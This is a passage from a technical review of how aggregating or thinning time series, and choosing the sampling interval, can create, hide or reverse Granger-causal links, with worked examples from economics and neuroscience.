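Rajaguru and colleagues prove that this happens in a first-order system of two series when the driving series has a unit root. If only the driven series has one, the direction of causality stays the same, because the driving series needs no differencing and its latest recorded value contains all the useful information about its past. A driving series that is a pure random walk also avoids the problem, since its changes are uncorrelated over time.

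They checked this on 100,000 randomly generated one-way models, each with 1,200 native observations. When they kept every third value, the false link was significant in 33% to 37% of samples if the driving series had a unit root, and in 5% if it did not. Keeping every twelfth value reduced the false-link rate to between 14% and 19%, but it also cut detection of the true link from at least 95% to between 9% and 34%. They drew coefficients from −10 to 10, so many of their models had stronger links than most economic data would, which makes the rates better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

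Another of their simulations used a native process with two lags, which removes the protection that first-order systems have. Skipping then produced a false first-lag coefficient in 37% of samples even when both series were stationary. In a simulation with three stationary series, they report a false-link rate of only 5%, but this is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. They set the direct effect of the second series on the first to zero and left the other coefficients free. The second series could then influence the first through the third, and skipping should make that indirect route look like a direct link, as it did in the three-series chain in the previous section.

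The same study used data from 2010 to 2014 for the VIX (an index of expected share-price volatility) and an index of VIX futures. On 1,029 trading days, each predicted the other at 15-second intervals. At one-minute intervals, the relationship was still mutual on 566 of those days and looked one-way on 440. At ten-minute intervals, the test found no link in either direction on 646 days. Part of this loss of detected links must come from the smaller sample, since a trading day of six and a half hours has 1,560 fifteen-second intervals but only 39 ten-minute ones.

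### Money and output

Whether money helps to predict output matters for theories in which changes in the money supply drive business cycles. Christiano and Eichenbaum tested this on US data with 12 lags of each series, using growth rates throughout. They measured money by M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking deposits. For output, they used a monthly index of industrial production and quarterly real gross national product (GNP). They also averaged the monthly levels of money and industrial production over each quarter to change the time step without changing the measure of output.

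The table gives their p-values. Each is the probability that, if money did not help predict output, the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed.

| Sample | Industrial production, monthly | Industrial production, quarterly | Real GNP, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–79 | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| 1961–79 | 0.093 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| 1952–83 | 0.327 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| 1961–83 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
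| 1952–85 | 0.406 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| 1961–85 | 0.215 | 0.107 | 0.041 |

Money is never significant at the 5% level in the monthly data, but it is significant in four of the six samples after quarterly averaging, even though having a third as many observations would normally make a link harder to detect. Christiano and Eichenbaum conclude that, in the samples that end before 1985, money predicts quarterly industrial production only because it stands in for missing data on past output.

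One reason to doubt this is that the six samples overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than six separate tests would. Another is that the comparison changes more than the time step, because 12 monthly lags cover one year and 12 quarterly lags cover three. Stock's figures for 1954–84 suggest that the longer span matters. His monthly p-value is 0.784, and his quarterly p-value is 0.062 with 12 lags but 0.187 with six.

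Stock also repeated the test on six overlapping ten-year periods. Averaging lowered the p-value in three and raised it in the other three. In 1974–84, for example, it rose from 0.053 to 0.717. He suspects that the relationship between money and output changed over the postwar period, and that treating the whole period as one stable process hid links within individual decades.

*Money Does Granger-Cause Output in the Bivariate Money—Output Relation* (1987) found a significant influence from money to output in the logarithms of the two series, but not in their growth rates. Its title states the positive result as the conclusion. If that is right, the monthly growth-rate test missed a real influence, and the quarterly finding may be correct. The p-values show that the result depends on the time step, but do not establish which result is false.

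### Fit a model in continuous time

One remedy is to state the hypothesis about a continuous-time process and derive what the recorded data should look like. In the simplest case, a matrix B gives the rate at which each series responds to the current values of all the series. Skip sampling at interval h then gives a first-order VAR with coefficient matrix exp(Bh), the matrix exponential. B also determines how the recorded errors are related. Averaging adds a moving-average term whose coefficients also depend on B. The analyst chooses the B that best fits the recorded data under these restrictions and tests whether the entry for X's effect on Y is zero. Because B does not depend on h, the hypothesis is the same for monthly and quarterly data.

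Approximating the restrictions can be risky. A simple shortcut replaces exp(Bh) with I + Bh, where I is the identity matrix. For a single series that decays at a rate of 0.5 per month, the exact quarterly coefficient is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, but the shortcut gives −0.5. In *Granger causality and the sampling of economic processes* (2006), McCrorie and Chambers tested causality between money and income with exact restrictions, approximate restrictions and no restrictions. They argue from this comparison that the exact restrictions are important.

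Estimates from a continuous-time model depend more heavily on the model's assumptions. In their second example, Christiano and Eichenbaum estimated how quickly US manufacturers of nondurable goods adjust their inventories. In their continuous-time model, firms close 95% of the gap between actual and desired inventories in 17 days. The corresponding discrete-time model gives 46 days with monthly data, 211 with quarterly data and 1,980 with annual data. The 17-day figure is the most plausible, since inventories typically amount to only a few days' production. But statistical tests rejected the restrictions of both models, and the continuous-time model fitted no better overall. Stock adds that sales and inventories appear to be cointegrated with unit roots, whereas the model assumes that they are stationary. The plausible 17-day estimate is therefore weak evidence that the continuous-time model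 is correct.

### Keep the finer series: mixed-frequency tests

Often only one of the series is coarse. A researcher with monthly interest rates and quarterly output would traditionally average the interest rates and test both series at quarterly intervals. Ghysels, Hill and Motegi (2016), in *Testing for Granger causality with mixed frequency data*, keep the monthly values. For each quarter, they stack the three monthly values and the quarterly one in a column of four numbers, then fit a VAR to the sequence of columns. Interest rates Granger-cause output if any of their monthly values from past quarters helps to predict output.

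Suppose that quarterly output responds positively to the first month of the previous quarter and negatively to the third:

Y(T) = X₁(T−1) − X₃(T−1) + noise

If the monthly values and the noise are all independent with variance 1, F from X to Y is ln 3, or 1.099 nats, in a test that uses the monthly values. F is zero with quarterly totals of X, because the two effects cancel, and 0.405 nats with only the last month of each quarter.

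Ghysels and colleagues show that their tests have more power than the usual low-frequency tests, both in finite samples and in large-sample theory for weak effects. The two kinds of test also gave very different results on US macroeconomic indicators.

The drawback is that a pair of series with k fine observations per coarse one needs (k+1)² coefficients for each lag. Monthly and quarterly data need 16, compared with 4 when both series are quarterly. Daily and quarterly data, with about 65 trading days in a quarter, need 4,356. For such large differences in frequency, Götz, Hecq and Smeekes (2015) use models that force many coefficients to share a few common patterns, and a Bayesian VAR. Ghysels and colleagues have proposed running many small regressions, each with a single fine-grained lag, and testing the largest coefficient.

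Keeping the source series at a finer resolution does not remove false feedback if the target is still aggregated. In the previous section's averaging example, X was a delayed, noisy copy of Y, and summing both in pairs created a false link from X to Y of 0.045 nats when one past total of each series was used. If Y is still summed in pairs but the two X values from the previous pair are used separately, the false link rises to 0.066 nats, because the separate values give more information about the part of Y that its total hides. Finer source data helps to detect real influences, but ruling out a false one requires finer data on the target.

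### Which data warrant most suspicion

A finding of mutual influence is most suspect when the data are totals or averages of persistent series and the reporting interval is longer than the delay of the suspected influence. For very persistent series, annual data may be worse than quarterly data. Prices and other series with unit roots are equally suspect, even when recorded as exact end-of-period values, because differencing turns those values into sums of the changes within each period. Pairs of a stock and a flow are suspect at any interval until the analyst has matched the recording methods or checked the result with additional lags.

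If the measured influence is much weaker in one direction than in the other, aggregation alone may explain the weaker influence. To test this, the analyst can fit a one-way model at the finest plausible time step, aggregate its output exactly as the publisher aggregated the real data, and compute F in the weaker direction. If F from the real data is no larger than F from the model, the data give no reason to believe in feedback.

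Finding no influence in annual data should carry little weight if the expected delay is a month or two. Skip-sampled stationary series are the safest for judging direction, if a model with one lag at the original sampling rate describes them well and no third series connects them.

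## Interpret dependence within a single time step

Suppose Y responds to X one day later. Of the seven daily responses to one week's X values, six occur in that same week. In weekly totals, most of the lagged influence therefore appears as dependence within a single week, which is the undirected component in Geweke's decomposition.

In the table, X is white noise with variance 1, and Y is the previous day's X plus separate noise of variance 1. The values are in nats and use the whole recorded past.

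| Days per total | F(X→Y) | Same-time dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.467 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.631 |

F from Y to X is zero in every row. By the previous section's rule of thumb, an analyst with monthly totals would need about 3,700 months of data for an even chance of detecting the lagged link. The same-time link would be obvious within a few years, but someone who reported only the directed measures would conclude that X and Y are unrelated.

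### Delays, common causes and definitions

In a 1988 article quoted in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models* (Breitung and Swanson, 2001), Granger wrote, "The true causal lag may be very small but never actually zero." As in 1969, he attributed apparent instantaneous causality to infrequent recording or a missing variable.

Finer data do not help when same-time dependence comes from an unrecorded series that drives both X and Y. Suppose such a series, W, reaches both after one day, and that W and the separate noises in X and Y are all white with variance 1. Same-time dependence is then 0.288 nats in daily data and in totals of any length. If W instead reaches X a day before it reaches Y, the daily data show an F of 0.288 nats from X to Y. The finer recording has then replaced an undirected link with a directed one, even though X does not affect Y.

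Some variables also move together by definition. A country's total exports, for example, include its car exports. If car exports and all other exports are independent and have equal variance, the same-time dependence between car exports and the total is 0.693 nats, which is also the value the table approaches as the aggregation period gets longer. No sampling rate will turn this dependence into a lag, because it isn't a causal influence.

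Granger's position is an assumption about causes, so accounting identities do not contradict it. It is also hard to apply to some economic variables. For example, nobody can say what a country's output was during a single second.

### What remains when the step is very long

Breitung and Swanson work out what happens as the number of native steps per total, k, grows without limit. They sum each stationary series over k steps and divide by √k, which keeps the variance finite. For a first-order VAR with coefficient matrix A and error covariance Ω, the totals approach white noise with covariance matrix

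(I − A)⁻¹ Ω (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + …, which adds up the effects of a shock over all later steps. In a long enough block, the effects of nearly every shock fade before the block ends, so the block's total includes them in full and earlier totals add almost no information. As the block length k grows, the covariance between neighbouring totals shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the covariance between more distant totals shrinks faster. All the causal information that was in the lags is then contained in (I − A)⁻¹.

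*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) describes the limit as a set of simultaneous equations, V = AV + U, in which the native coefficients act within a single step. This gives economists some justification for using simultaneous equations to model processes that take time. Franklin Fisher argued for a correspondence between the two in 1970, but he assumed that the noise stays constant within each recorded interval. Fan and colleagues object that noise also represents unmeasured influences, which can change within the interval.

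The covariance matrix does not determine A, however. For the process in the table it is

[ 1  1 ; 1  2 ]

Reversing the influence leaves the limiting matrix unchanged if Y is white noise with variance 2 and X is half of the previous day's Y plus noise of variance 0.5. If the noise is Gaussian, very long totals cannot distinguish the two processes, however many are observed.

As the gaps between samples grow, same-time dependence in skip-sampled data approaches a different limit, set by the ordinary covariance of the series at a single moment. The influence of a source without memory does not appear in that covariance, as in the first section's example. If the table's X instead has a coefficient of 0.8 on its own past, the limit is 0.636 nats. A missing same-time link is therefore weaker evidence of no influence in skip-sampled data than in totals.

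### Rule out a spurious same-time link

With three or more series, analysts often look at partial correlations, which measure the correlation left between two series after removing whatever the other recorded series explain linearly. Breitung and Swanson consider two series, y and z, that do not influence each other. The partial correlation of y and z goes to zero as k grows if the native errors are uncorrelated between series, no relevant series is missing, and at least one of y and z influences none of the other recorded series. This result holds for averaged stationary series and for differenced unit-root series, whether averaged or skip-sampled.

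The last condition excludes common effects. In their example, y and z are independent white noises and both drive x:

x(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·z(t−1) + noise

All noises have variance 1. In the limit, the partial correlation of y and z given x is

−ab / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

which is −0.5 when a = b = 1. (The 2001 draft prints −ab/(a² + b² + 1), which is the partial covariance.) If x is high in a month when y was low, z was probably high. Controlling for x therefore makes two unrelated causes look like substitutes for each other. Their plain correlation is still zero, so it is worth computing both.

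The limiting matrix shows that a slightly weaker condition is enough, that no other recorded series responds directly to both y and z. But both conditions concern the native process, and coarse data alone cannot confirm either of them.

The limit also doesn't show how long an interval each total must cover. Breitung and Swanson simulated a chain in which x drives y and y drives z, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Each series also depends on its own previous value. The partial correlation of x and z given y should disappear in the limit. The table shows how often a 5% test on 100 totals falsely detected a partial correlation.

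| Steps per total | Own coefficient 0.4 | Own coefficient 0.6 | Own coefficient 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 33% | 61% |
| 20 | 8% | 19% | 98% |
| 100 | 7% | 7% | 47% |
| 500 | 7% | 7% | 11% |

A shock to a single series with coefficient 0.8 decays by 99% within 21 steps. Its effect on z lasts much longer because it passes through three such series, and much of that effect falls in later blocks. If the native step were a day, totals over 100 days would still produce the false link in almost half of samples.

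Skip-sampled stationary series lack even this protection. In the same chain with coefficient 0.8, the partial correlation of x and z approaches −0.24 as the gaps grow, so longer gaps never remove the false link. The negative sign is also misleading, because every influence in the chain is positive.

### Assume an order

A structural VAR adds a matrix B₀ of same-time effects to the usual lagged ones:

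v(t) = B₀ v(t) + B₁ v(t−1) + … + e(t)

The errors e(t) are now independent between series. For two series, the covariance of an ordinary VAR's errors gives three numbers, but the structural model needs four: two error variances and an effect in each direction. Economists often make up for the missing number by ordering the variables and letting each affect only those after it within a step. They might assume, for example, that output cannot react to interest rates within the month.

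The order cannot be determined from the data alone. Granger pointed out in 1969 that some such order always fits but is not unique, so a model can have "a spurious causal-chain appearance". With the matrix [ 1  1 ; 1  2 ], putting X first gives X an effect of 1 on Y, while putting Y first gives Y an effect of 0.5 on X, and both orders fit perfectly. The choice has to come from knowledge of how quickly each variable can react, and it becomes harder to defend as the time step gets longer. For example, it may be reasonable to claim that output does not respond within a month, but not that it does not respond within a year.

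The order also affects the lagged coefficients. Suppose X(t) depends on X(t−1) with a coefficient of 0.8, and Y(t) equals X(t) plus noise. An ordinary VAR gives X(t−1) a coefficient of 0.8 in the equation for Y(t). This coefficient stays at 0.8 if Y comes first in the order, but becomes zero if X comes first, because the equation then includes X(t), which accounts for the whole effect. F does not change with the order, since it measures prediction from the past.

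### Use the shape of the noise

Covariances alone cannot determine the direction of a link within a single time step, but other features of the distribution sometimes can. Suppose X and a separate noise n are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + n. When X is used to predict Y, the error is n, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, which identifies X → Y as the right direction. If the variables were Gaussian, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions and would not reveal which direction is right.

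*Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) applies this idea to time series with a method called VAR-LiNGAM. In its simpler version, the analyst fits an ordinary VAR, finds the same-time effects whose removal leaves its errors independent, and then adjusts the lagged coefficients for those effects. The analyst doesn't have to specify the causal order of the variables in advance, but the method assumes linear effects, independent non-Gaussian errors, no unrecorded common causes and no causal loops within a time step.

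Non-Gaussian errors are common in finance and in brain recordings, where the variance changes over time. But Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that the method is likely to fail completely if the errors are close to Gaussian. They suggest repeating the analysis on resampled data to see how much the estimates vary, which is more informative than a formal test for non-Gaussianity.

Averaging makes it harder to use non-Gaussianity to find the direction of same-time dependence, because sums of many independent values tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Fan and colleagues tested DirectLiNGAM, a related method for data without a time order, on 10,000 observations of a simple pair with uniformly distributed noise. It found the right direction almost every time when k was small, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as k rose from 3 to 30. Heavy-tailed noise should stay non-Gaussian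 through more summing than uniform noise does. Even so, the totals with the most same-time dependence usually have the least non-Gaussianity left to show its direction.

### Use patterns of conditional independence

A third series can also reveal the direction of a link. Suppose y and z are both linked to x. If y and z are unrelated until the analyst controls for x, both links must point into x. If they are related until the analyst controls for x, the links cannot both point into x.

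*Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) describes PCMCI+, which combines these rules with time order. The method first selects likely lagged causes of each series, then tests the remaining links while controlling for the lagged causes of both series and for various sets of same-time neighbours. A series' own past helps orient same-time links. If X(t−1) affects X(t), and the relation between X(t−1) and Y(t) disappears only after controlling for X(t), the same-time link must run from X to Y. An isolated link between two series that don't depend on their own pasts stays undirected.

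(Runge's 2026 revision corrects the stopping rule of the first phase, which in the original pseudocode could end too early. It leaves the numerical results unchanged.)

In Runge's simulations with Gaussian noise and many variables, PCMCI+ correctly oriented more than twice the share of same-time links that competing methods did. When half of the series had non-Gaussian noise, a version of LiNGAM did better than PCMCI+ if the series had little memory, but much worse if they had a lot. The simulated processes had real same-time effects, so these results do not show whether PCMCI+ finds the right direction when aggregation creates the same-time links.

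PCMCI+ may keep false links in aggregated data. In the chain simulation above, a test very similar to the ones it uses kept a false link in 98% of samples at k = 20. Nonlinear effects add another problem, because a total of y does not determine the individual values through which the influence passed. Fan and colleagues summed pairs of values from structures in which x and z should be independent given y. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejected this independence in 58% of samples when both links were nonlinear, but in only 5% when at least one was linear. Common effects kept their characteristic pattern even with nonlinear links. When Fan and colleagues gave the algorithm the linked pairs in advance, it consistently oriented the links correctly.

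PCMCI+ also assumes that the data include every common cause, that there is no measurement error and that influences do not cancel exactly. Butler and colleagues describe a variant, LPCMCI, that allows for missing common causes and marks them with a two-headed arrow. The arrow does not identify the hidden cause, and LPCMCI needs much more computation than PCMCI+.

### When to leave the link undirected

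No data-based method can yet establish direction from the same-time correlation between two series totaled over long periods if their errors are nearly Gaussian. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe made this claim in 2012 about highly aggregated data in general. That was too strong for data with non-Gaussian errors, because VAR-LiNGAM had appeared in 2010.

An analyst should leave such a link undirected unless outside evidence indicates how quickly each variable can respond. Even then, the link should stay undirected if a missing common cause is plausible, if one variable contains part of the other, or if the direction changes when the analyst resamples the data or tries another defensible order.

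Two variables can also affect each other within the same time step, and this is likely in coarse data. If prices affect sales within days and sales affect prices within weeks, both effects occur within one quarter. An analysis that assumes a causal order within the quarter will find only one of them. VAR-LiNGAM and PCMCI+ can't recover both either, because they assume there are no loops within a step. Quarterly data can show that prices and sales are related and how strongly, but separating the two effects requires weekly data or an outside event that changed one of the variables.

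## Choose a sampling interval to match the causal delay

Economists usually have to accept the interval at which an agency publishes data, but a laboratory that records electrical brain signals 1,000 times a second can keep every value or only some of them. Neuroscientists often reduce such recordings to between 100 and 500 samples a second before a Granger analysis. Whether this helps depends mainly on how the new interval compares with the causal delay.

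### A model with a 30-millisecond delay

Barnett and Seth solve the problem exactly for two continuous signals, in which Y drives X after a delay τ:

dX(t) = [ −aX(t) + cY(t−τ) ] dt + noise

dY(t) = −bY(t) dt + noise

The two noises are independent, and each adds variance at a rate of 1 per millisecond. Without further input, a disturbance decays by about 63% in one relaxation time, which is 1/a = 5 ms for X and 1/b = 6 ms for Y. The coupling time 1/c is 8 ms, and the delay is 30 ms.

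Suppose we predict X a very short time h ahead. A predictor that uses both pasts includes Y(t−τ), the value currently driving X, so its error variance is about h, from the noise alone. A predictor that uses only X's past estimates Y(t−τ) from how X has moved. If that estimate has error variance P, it adds c²Ph² to the variance of the prediction error. The ratio of the two prediction error variances is then about 1 + c²Ph, so F ≈ c²Ph.

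P settles where new uncertainty about Y balances what disappears. Y's noise adds 1 per millisecond, Y's own decay removes 2bP, and the information in X removes c²P². Setting 1 − 2bP − c²P² = 0 gives

c²P = √(b² + c²) − b

This is the zero-horizon rate, the Granger causality per unit of time for very short predictions. Here it equals 5/24 − 4/24, or 1/24 nat per millisecond. Barnett and Seth get the same formula by taking the limit of F/h as h approaches zero. The formula contains neither the delay nor X's relaxation time. P is 2.67, compared with a variance of 3 for Y, so X's own record provides very little information about Y.

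### Why causality rises, dips and peaks

The table gives F from Y to X, in nats, calculated from Barnett and Seth's formulas. The values in the middle column are based on only the sampled values. Those in the last column are based on predicting equally far ahead from the complete continuous past, and Barnett and Seth treat them as the true values.

| Sampling interval (ms) | F from the samples | F from the complete past |
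|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.205 |
| 11 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| 13 | 0.087 | 0.218 |
| 16 | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.226 |
| 24 | 0.023 | 0.227 |
| 30 | 0.118 | 0.228 |
| 33 | 0.169 | 0.203 |
| 40 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At the shortest intervals, F grows roughly in proportion to the interval, at a little under 1/24 nat per millisecond. The growth slows at longer intervals because the effect of older pushes on X decays.

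The dips occur when no Y sample falls near the lag at which Y correlates most strongly with X. That lag is 32.6 ms because the influence takes 30 ms to arrive and X accumulates it gradually, which adds another 2.6 ms. The record contains Y only at lags that are whole multiples of the sampling interval. Intervals of 11, 16 and 33 ms all have a multiple within a millisecond of 32.6 ms. The closest multiples for a 24 ms interval are 24 and 48 ms, which miss by about 9 and 15 ms. Since Y's relaxation time is only 6 ms, neither value is a good substitute, and the sampled record retains only a tenth of the true F. The dip at 13 ms is shallower because every Y value is within 6.5 ms of a recorded one.

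Past the delay, the Y values that matter have not yet occurred when the prediction is made. The predictor has to extrapolate from Y's latest value, and F eventually falls by a factor of e for every 3 ms added to the interval. (Barnett and Seth give the rate of this decay as the smaller of a and b, but their formulas for the error variances imply twice that.)

The severity of the dips depends on the memory of both series. The dips nearly vanish if the delay is about as long as the relaxation times, and F then peaks at a sampling interval between one and two delays. Distortion is also fairly mild if Y changes slowly and X reacts quickly, because each recorded Y value is then close to the unrecorded values around it. It is severe if Y changes quickly and X reacts slowly.

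### Detecting the link in a recording of fixed length

Detection depends on the number of observations as well as on F, and a longer interval leaves fewer observations. A recording of T milliseconds sampled every Δ milliseconds gives m = T/Δ observations. Barnett and Seth found that the Akaike information criterion, a standard criterion for choosing the number of lags, selects about τ/Δ lags, with a minimum of one. In large samples, m times the estimated F follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per lag and a mean of mF plus the number of lags.

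The fastest sampling is not the best. At very short intervals, F is proportional to Δ and m is proportional to 1/Δ, so mF levels off at T/24, which is about 42 in a 1,000 ms recording. But the number of lags keeps growing as Δ shrinks, and each one adds random variation. The average upward bias in F, which is the number of lags divided by m, stays at about τ/T, or 0.03 nats, while the true F shrinks towards zero.

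The next table applies the same distribution to a 1,000 ms recording tested at the 5% level. The figures for the longest intervals are rough because the theory assumes a large sample.

| Sampling interval (ms) | Observations | Lags | Real link missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 60 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 3 | 333 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 11% |
| 16 | 62 | 2 | 16% |
| 24 | 41 | 1 | 84% |
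| 33 | 30 | 1 | 39% |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 94% |

The best interval here is around a tenth of the delay. F is nearly twice as large at 33 ms as at 3 ms, but sampling at 33 ms gives one-eleventh as many observations. In a 500 ms recording, even sampling every 3 ms would miss the link about 23% of the time.

If the number of observations is fixed but the duration can vary, as when each measurement is expensive, the best interval is instead slightly longer than the delay, whatever the number of observations. Choosing this interval is risky unless the delay is known precisely, because F drops from 0.169 at 33 ms to 0.060 at 40 ms.

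Barnett and Seth checked their theory with 10,000 simulated runs of 8,000 ms at each interval from 1 to 60 ms, choosing the number of lags separately for every run. The average F, corrected for bias, agreed closely with the formulas. Missed detections peaked between 15 and 30 ms, fell near the delay, and then rose steeply. For recordings of this length, the large-sample formula predicts misses in about a fifth of runs at 24 ms, 7% at 40 ms, 86% at 50 ms and 95% at 60 ms. Making a recording eight times longer therefore recovers most of the detections missed between 15 and 30 ms, but almost none of those missed at twice the delay.

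In the direction with no influence, the false detection rate stayed near the intended 5%. It was somewhat higher at long intervals and at intervals just below the delay, which Barnett and Seth attribute to small samples and to fitting a finite number of lags.

### When sampling can create a reverse link

F from X to Y stays at zero however coarsely we sample this model. Barnett and Seth found this somewhat surprising, but it follows from Y being a first-order process that receives no input from X. Once we know Y's latest recorded value, X's past doesn't improve our prediction of Y.

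In *Noncausality in Continuous Time Models*, Comte and Renault (1996) compared definitions of noncausality in continuous and discrete time and looked for conditions that avoid aliasing, in which different continuous processes produce the same sampled record. As Barnett and Seth restate their results, sampling can create a false link only if the continuous process has longer memory than a first-order process, which is also the rule for skip-sampled VARs.

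Barnett and Seth add that the analysis appears to rule out false links between any two single series in their class of models. That seems too strong. Let Y respond to a weighted sum Z of its own past, and let X track the same sum without affecting Y:

dY = [ −0.2Y − Z ] dt + noise

dZ = [ −0.2Z + Y ] dt

dX = [ −0.2X + Y ] dt + a little noise

A continuous record of Y determines Z exactly, so X does not help predict Y. If we record X and Y only once per time unit, the sampled Y values leave Z uncertain, and X provides information about it. The false link from X to Y approaches a non-negligible 0.115 nats as the noise in X shrinks. The absence of a reverse link in the 30 ms model therefore does not rule one out for a target that oscillates or has a long memory.

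### Gaps that come from rhythms

Granger causality can also vanish at certain sampling intervals because the signals are rhythmic. *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) simulated two neurons, x and y, with a connection only from y to x. Each neuron's voltage builds up under random input until it reaches a threshold, then the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The membrane's time constant was 20 ms, and the voltage stayed at rest for 2 ms after each firing.

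They sampled the voltages every 0.5 ms for a million milliseconds and used 20 lags. F was 0.00083 nats from y to x and 0.00001 from x to y. The second value is what 20 lags with no predictive power would produce on average in two million observations, so the analysis recovered the wiring correctly. The first value is also tiny, and it stood out from chance only because the recording was so long.

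When Zhou and colleagues sampled the same recording at different intervals, F for the real link repeatedly dropped almost to zero. The drops were almost evenly spaced, one for about every 2 ms added to the interval, which they estimated as a frequency of about 500 Hz. They found the same pattern in voltages and firing times. F also fell linearly to zero as sampling became finer, as in Barnett and Seth's model, and it disappeared at long intervals.

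They trace the even spacing to rhythms in the signals, which show up as peaks in the power spectrum. In a simple linear case, two series have equal noise and equal decay rates, and drive each other with equal strength but opposite signs, so a disturbance passes back and forth between them with some period. The effect of one series on the other after an interval h is then proportional to sin(2πh/period), so both the effect and F are exactly zero whenever h is a multiple of half the period. The earlier pair of series whose links vanished at every even k is a discrete version of this case.

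Barnett and Seth's model has no such spectral peak, and its dips are unevenly spaced. They lie between 15 and 30 ms, between 10 and 15 ms, and so on, getting closer together as the interval shortens. Plotting F against the interval can therefore help distinguish a delay from a rhythm, at least when there is only one delay. Barnett and Seth expect a spread of delays to blur the dips, and several distinct delays or mutual influence to produce a more complicated pattern.

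### Make the history reach the delay

A short interval helps only if the predictor's history is long enough. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated a smoothly varying signal x and a second signal y. They made y by filtering x, delaying it by about 50 samples, and adding separate noise that made up 20% of y's power.

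Two versions of the Granger test could not reliably detect the influence with fewer than 50 lags. Transfer entropy, estimated by sorting the values into two bins, did worse, detecting the influence only when the history length matched the delay. Other numbers of bins gave similar results.

They then fixed the history at five lags and thinned the data instead, keeping every k-th value. The Granger test worked best when k was roughly between 10 and 50, the range in which the 50-sample delay falls between the first and fifth recorded lags. Below that range, the five lags end before the influence arrives, and above it, the influence arrives within a single recorded step.

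Staying within this window is necessary but may not be sufficient. For the 30 ms model, it allows any interval from 6 to 30 ms, including the 24 ms that nearly destroys the link. Butler and colleagues' x varies smoothly enough that its missing values can be largely inferred from the recorded ones, but Barnett and Seth's Y changes too fast for that. The interval has to be short compared with the source's memory as well as the delay.

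A longer history is not always better. Butler and colleagues describe a study of two brain regions, sampled every millisecond, with an expected delay of about 8 ms between them. The estimated influence was weak with short histories, strongest with around eight lags, and weaker again with many more.

They also tested several newer causal discovery algorithms from machine learning on data in which x either caused y or was independent of it. Whether an algorithm recovered the correct graph depended heavily on the history length and the amount of thinning, and the settings that worked differed between algorithms. Users of newer methods therefore still need to choose a time step. General benchmarks give little guidance on this choice. In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven algorithms more than 110,000 times under eight complications, such as missing data and measurement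 error, but sampling rate was not one of them.

### Why there is no causal Nyquist rate yet

Sampling a signal at more than twice its highest frequency loses no information (the Nyquist–Shannon theorem). Analysts would like a similar threshold for causal inference, a sampling rate above which the data give the right causal graph.

Butler and colleagues consider defining the sampling rate needed to identify causes in terms of the filter that turns the cause into its effect. If the filter passes only frequencies below some limit, its output contains only those frequencies, and the limit suggests a sampling rate. But many filters have no upper limit, such as a high-pass filter, which lets through everything above a certain frequency. An analysis can also identify the causes correctly when the signals are sampled too slowly to be reconstructed. Butler and colleagues leave open whether a good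 definition exists.

A causal Nyquist rate would be hard to find for the 30 ms model. The model's filter weakens high frequencies but never removes them, so the usual sampling theorem gives no finite rate. The delay largely determines which intervals work, yet lengthening it does not change how strongly the filter passes any frequency. Detection also does not improve steadily with the sampling rate. The link is detected more often with a 33 ms interval than with a 24 ms one, and in a short recording 3 ms works better than 0.5 ms. A causal Nyquist rate could at best be the rate at which the sampled data contain enough information. The best rate for finding a link would still depend on the recording length and the number of lags.

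### Known, bounded and unknown delays

If the delay is known, the analyst should start with an interval of around a tenth of the delay and enough lags to cover the delay plus the target's relaxation time. For the 30 ms model, that is about 3 ms and 12 lags. The interval should also be shorter than the source's memory, which the analyst can estimate from how quickly the source's autocorrelation decays in the finest data available. A recording with an 8 ms interval should stay at 8 ms. Thinning it to 24 ms would be a serious mistake, and 32 ms would work only if the delay estimate is accurate. If the only data available have an interval between half the delay and the full delay, or much longer than the delay, finding no link is very weak evidence that none exists.

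Often only a range of delays is known. Barnett and Seth give 10 to 50 ms as typical for synaptic delays between neurons. The sampling interval then can't exceed the shortest plausible delay, and the model's history has to cover the longest. With an interval of 2 ms, covering 50 ms takes 25 lags. If the recording is too short to support that many, an interval of 5 ms needs only 10 lags and still places two samples within the shortest delay. The minimum number of lags is the longest delay divided by the shortest, which is five here. Using five lags would require an interval of exactly 10 ms, and small timing errors could then affect detection of the shortest delays. Simulating a delayed link at each end of the range, with the same length as the real recording, shows which of these settings can detect it.

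If the delay is unknown, Barnett and Seth recommend testing a range of sampling rates. The analyst can record as fast as the equipment allows, downsample the recording to several intervals, and keep the history about the same length in milliseconds. A link that appears at only one interval is less trustworthy than one that changes smoothly with the interval or dips in a recognizable pattern. At the finest intervals, F divided by the interval should level off at the zero-horizon rate, which is easier to compare between recordings than F itself.

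Trying many intervals and reporting the best one makes false links more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false link 40% of the time, although the rate is somewhat lower for tests on the same recording because they overlap. A simple safeguard is to choose the interval on one part of the recording and test the link on another. If the tests find no link at any interval, the analyst should report the range of delays the histories covered and the smallest F the test could have detected.

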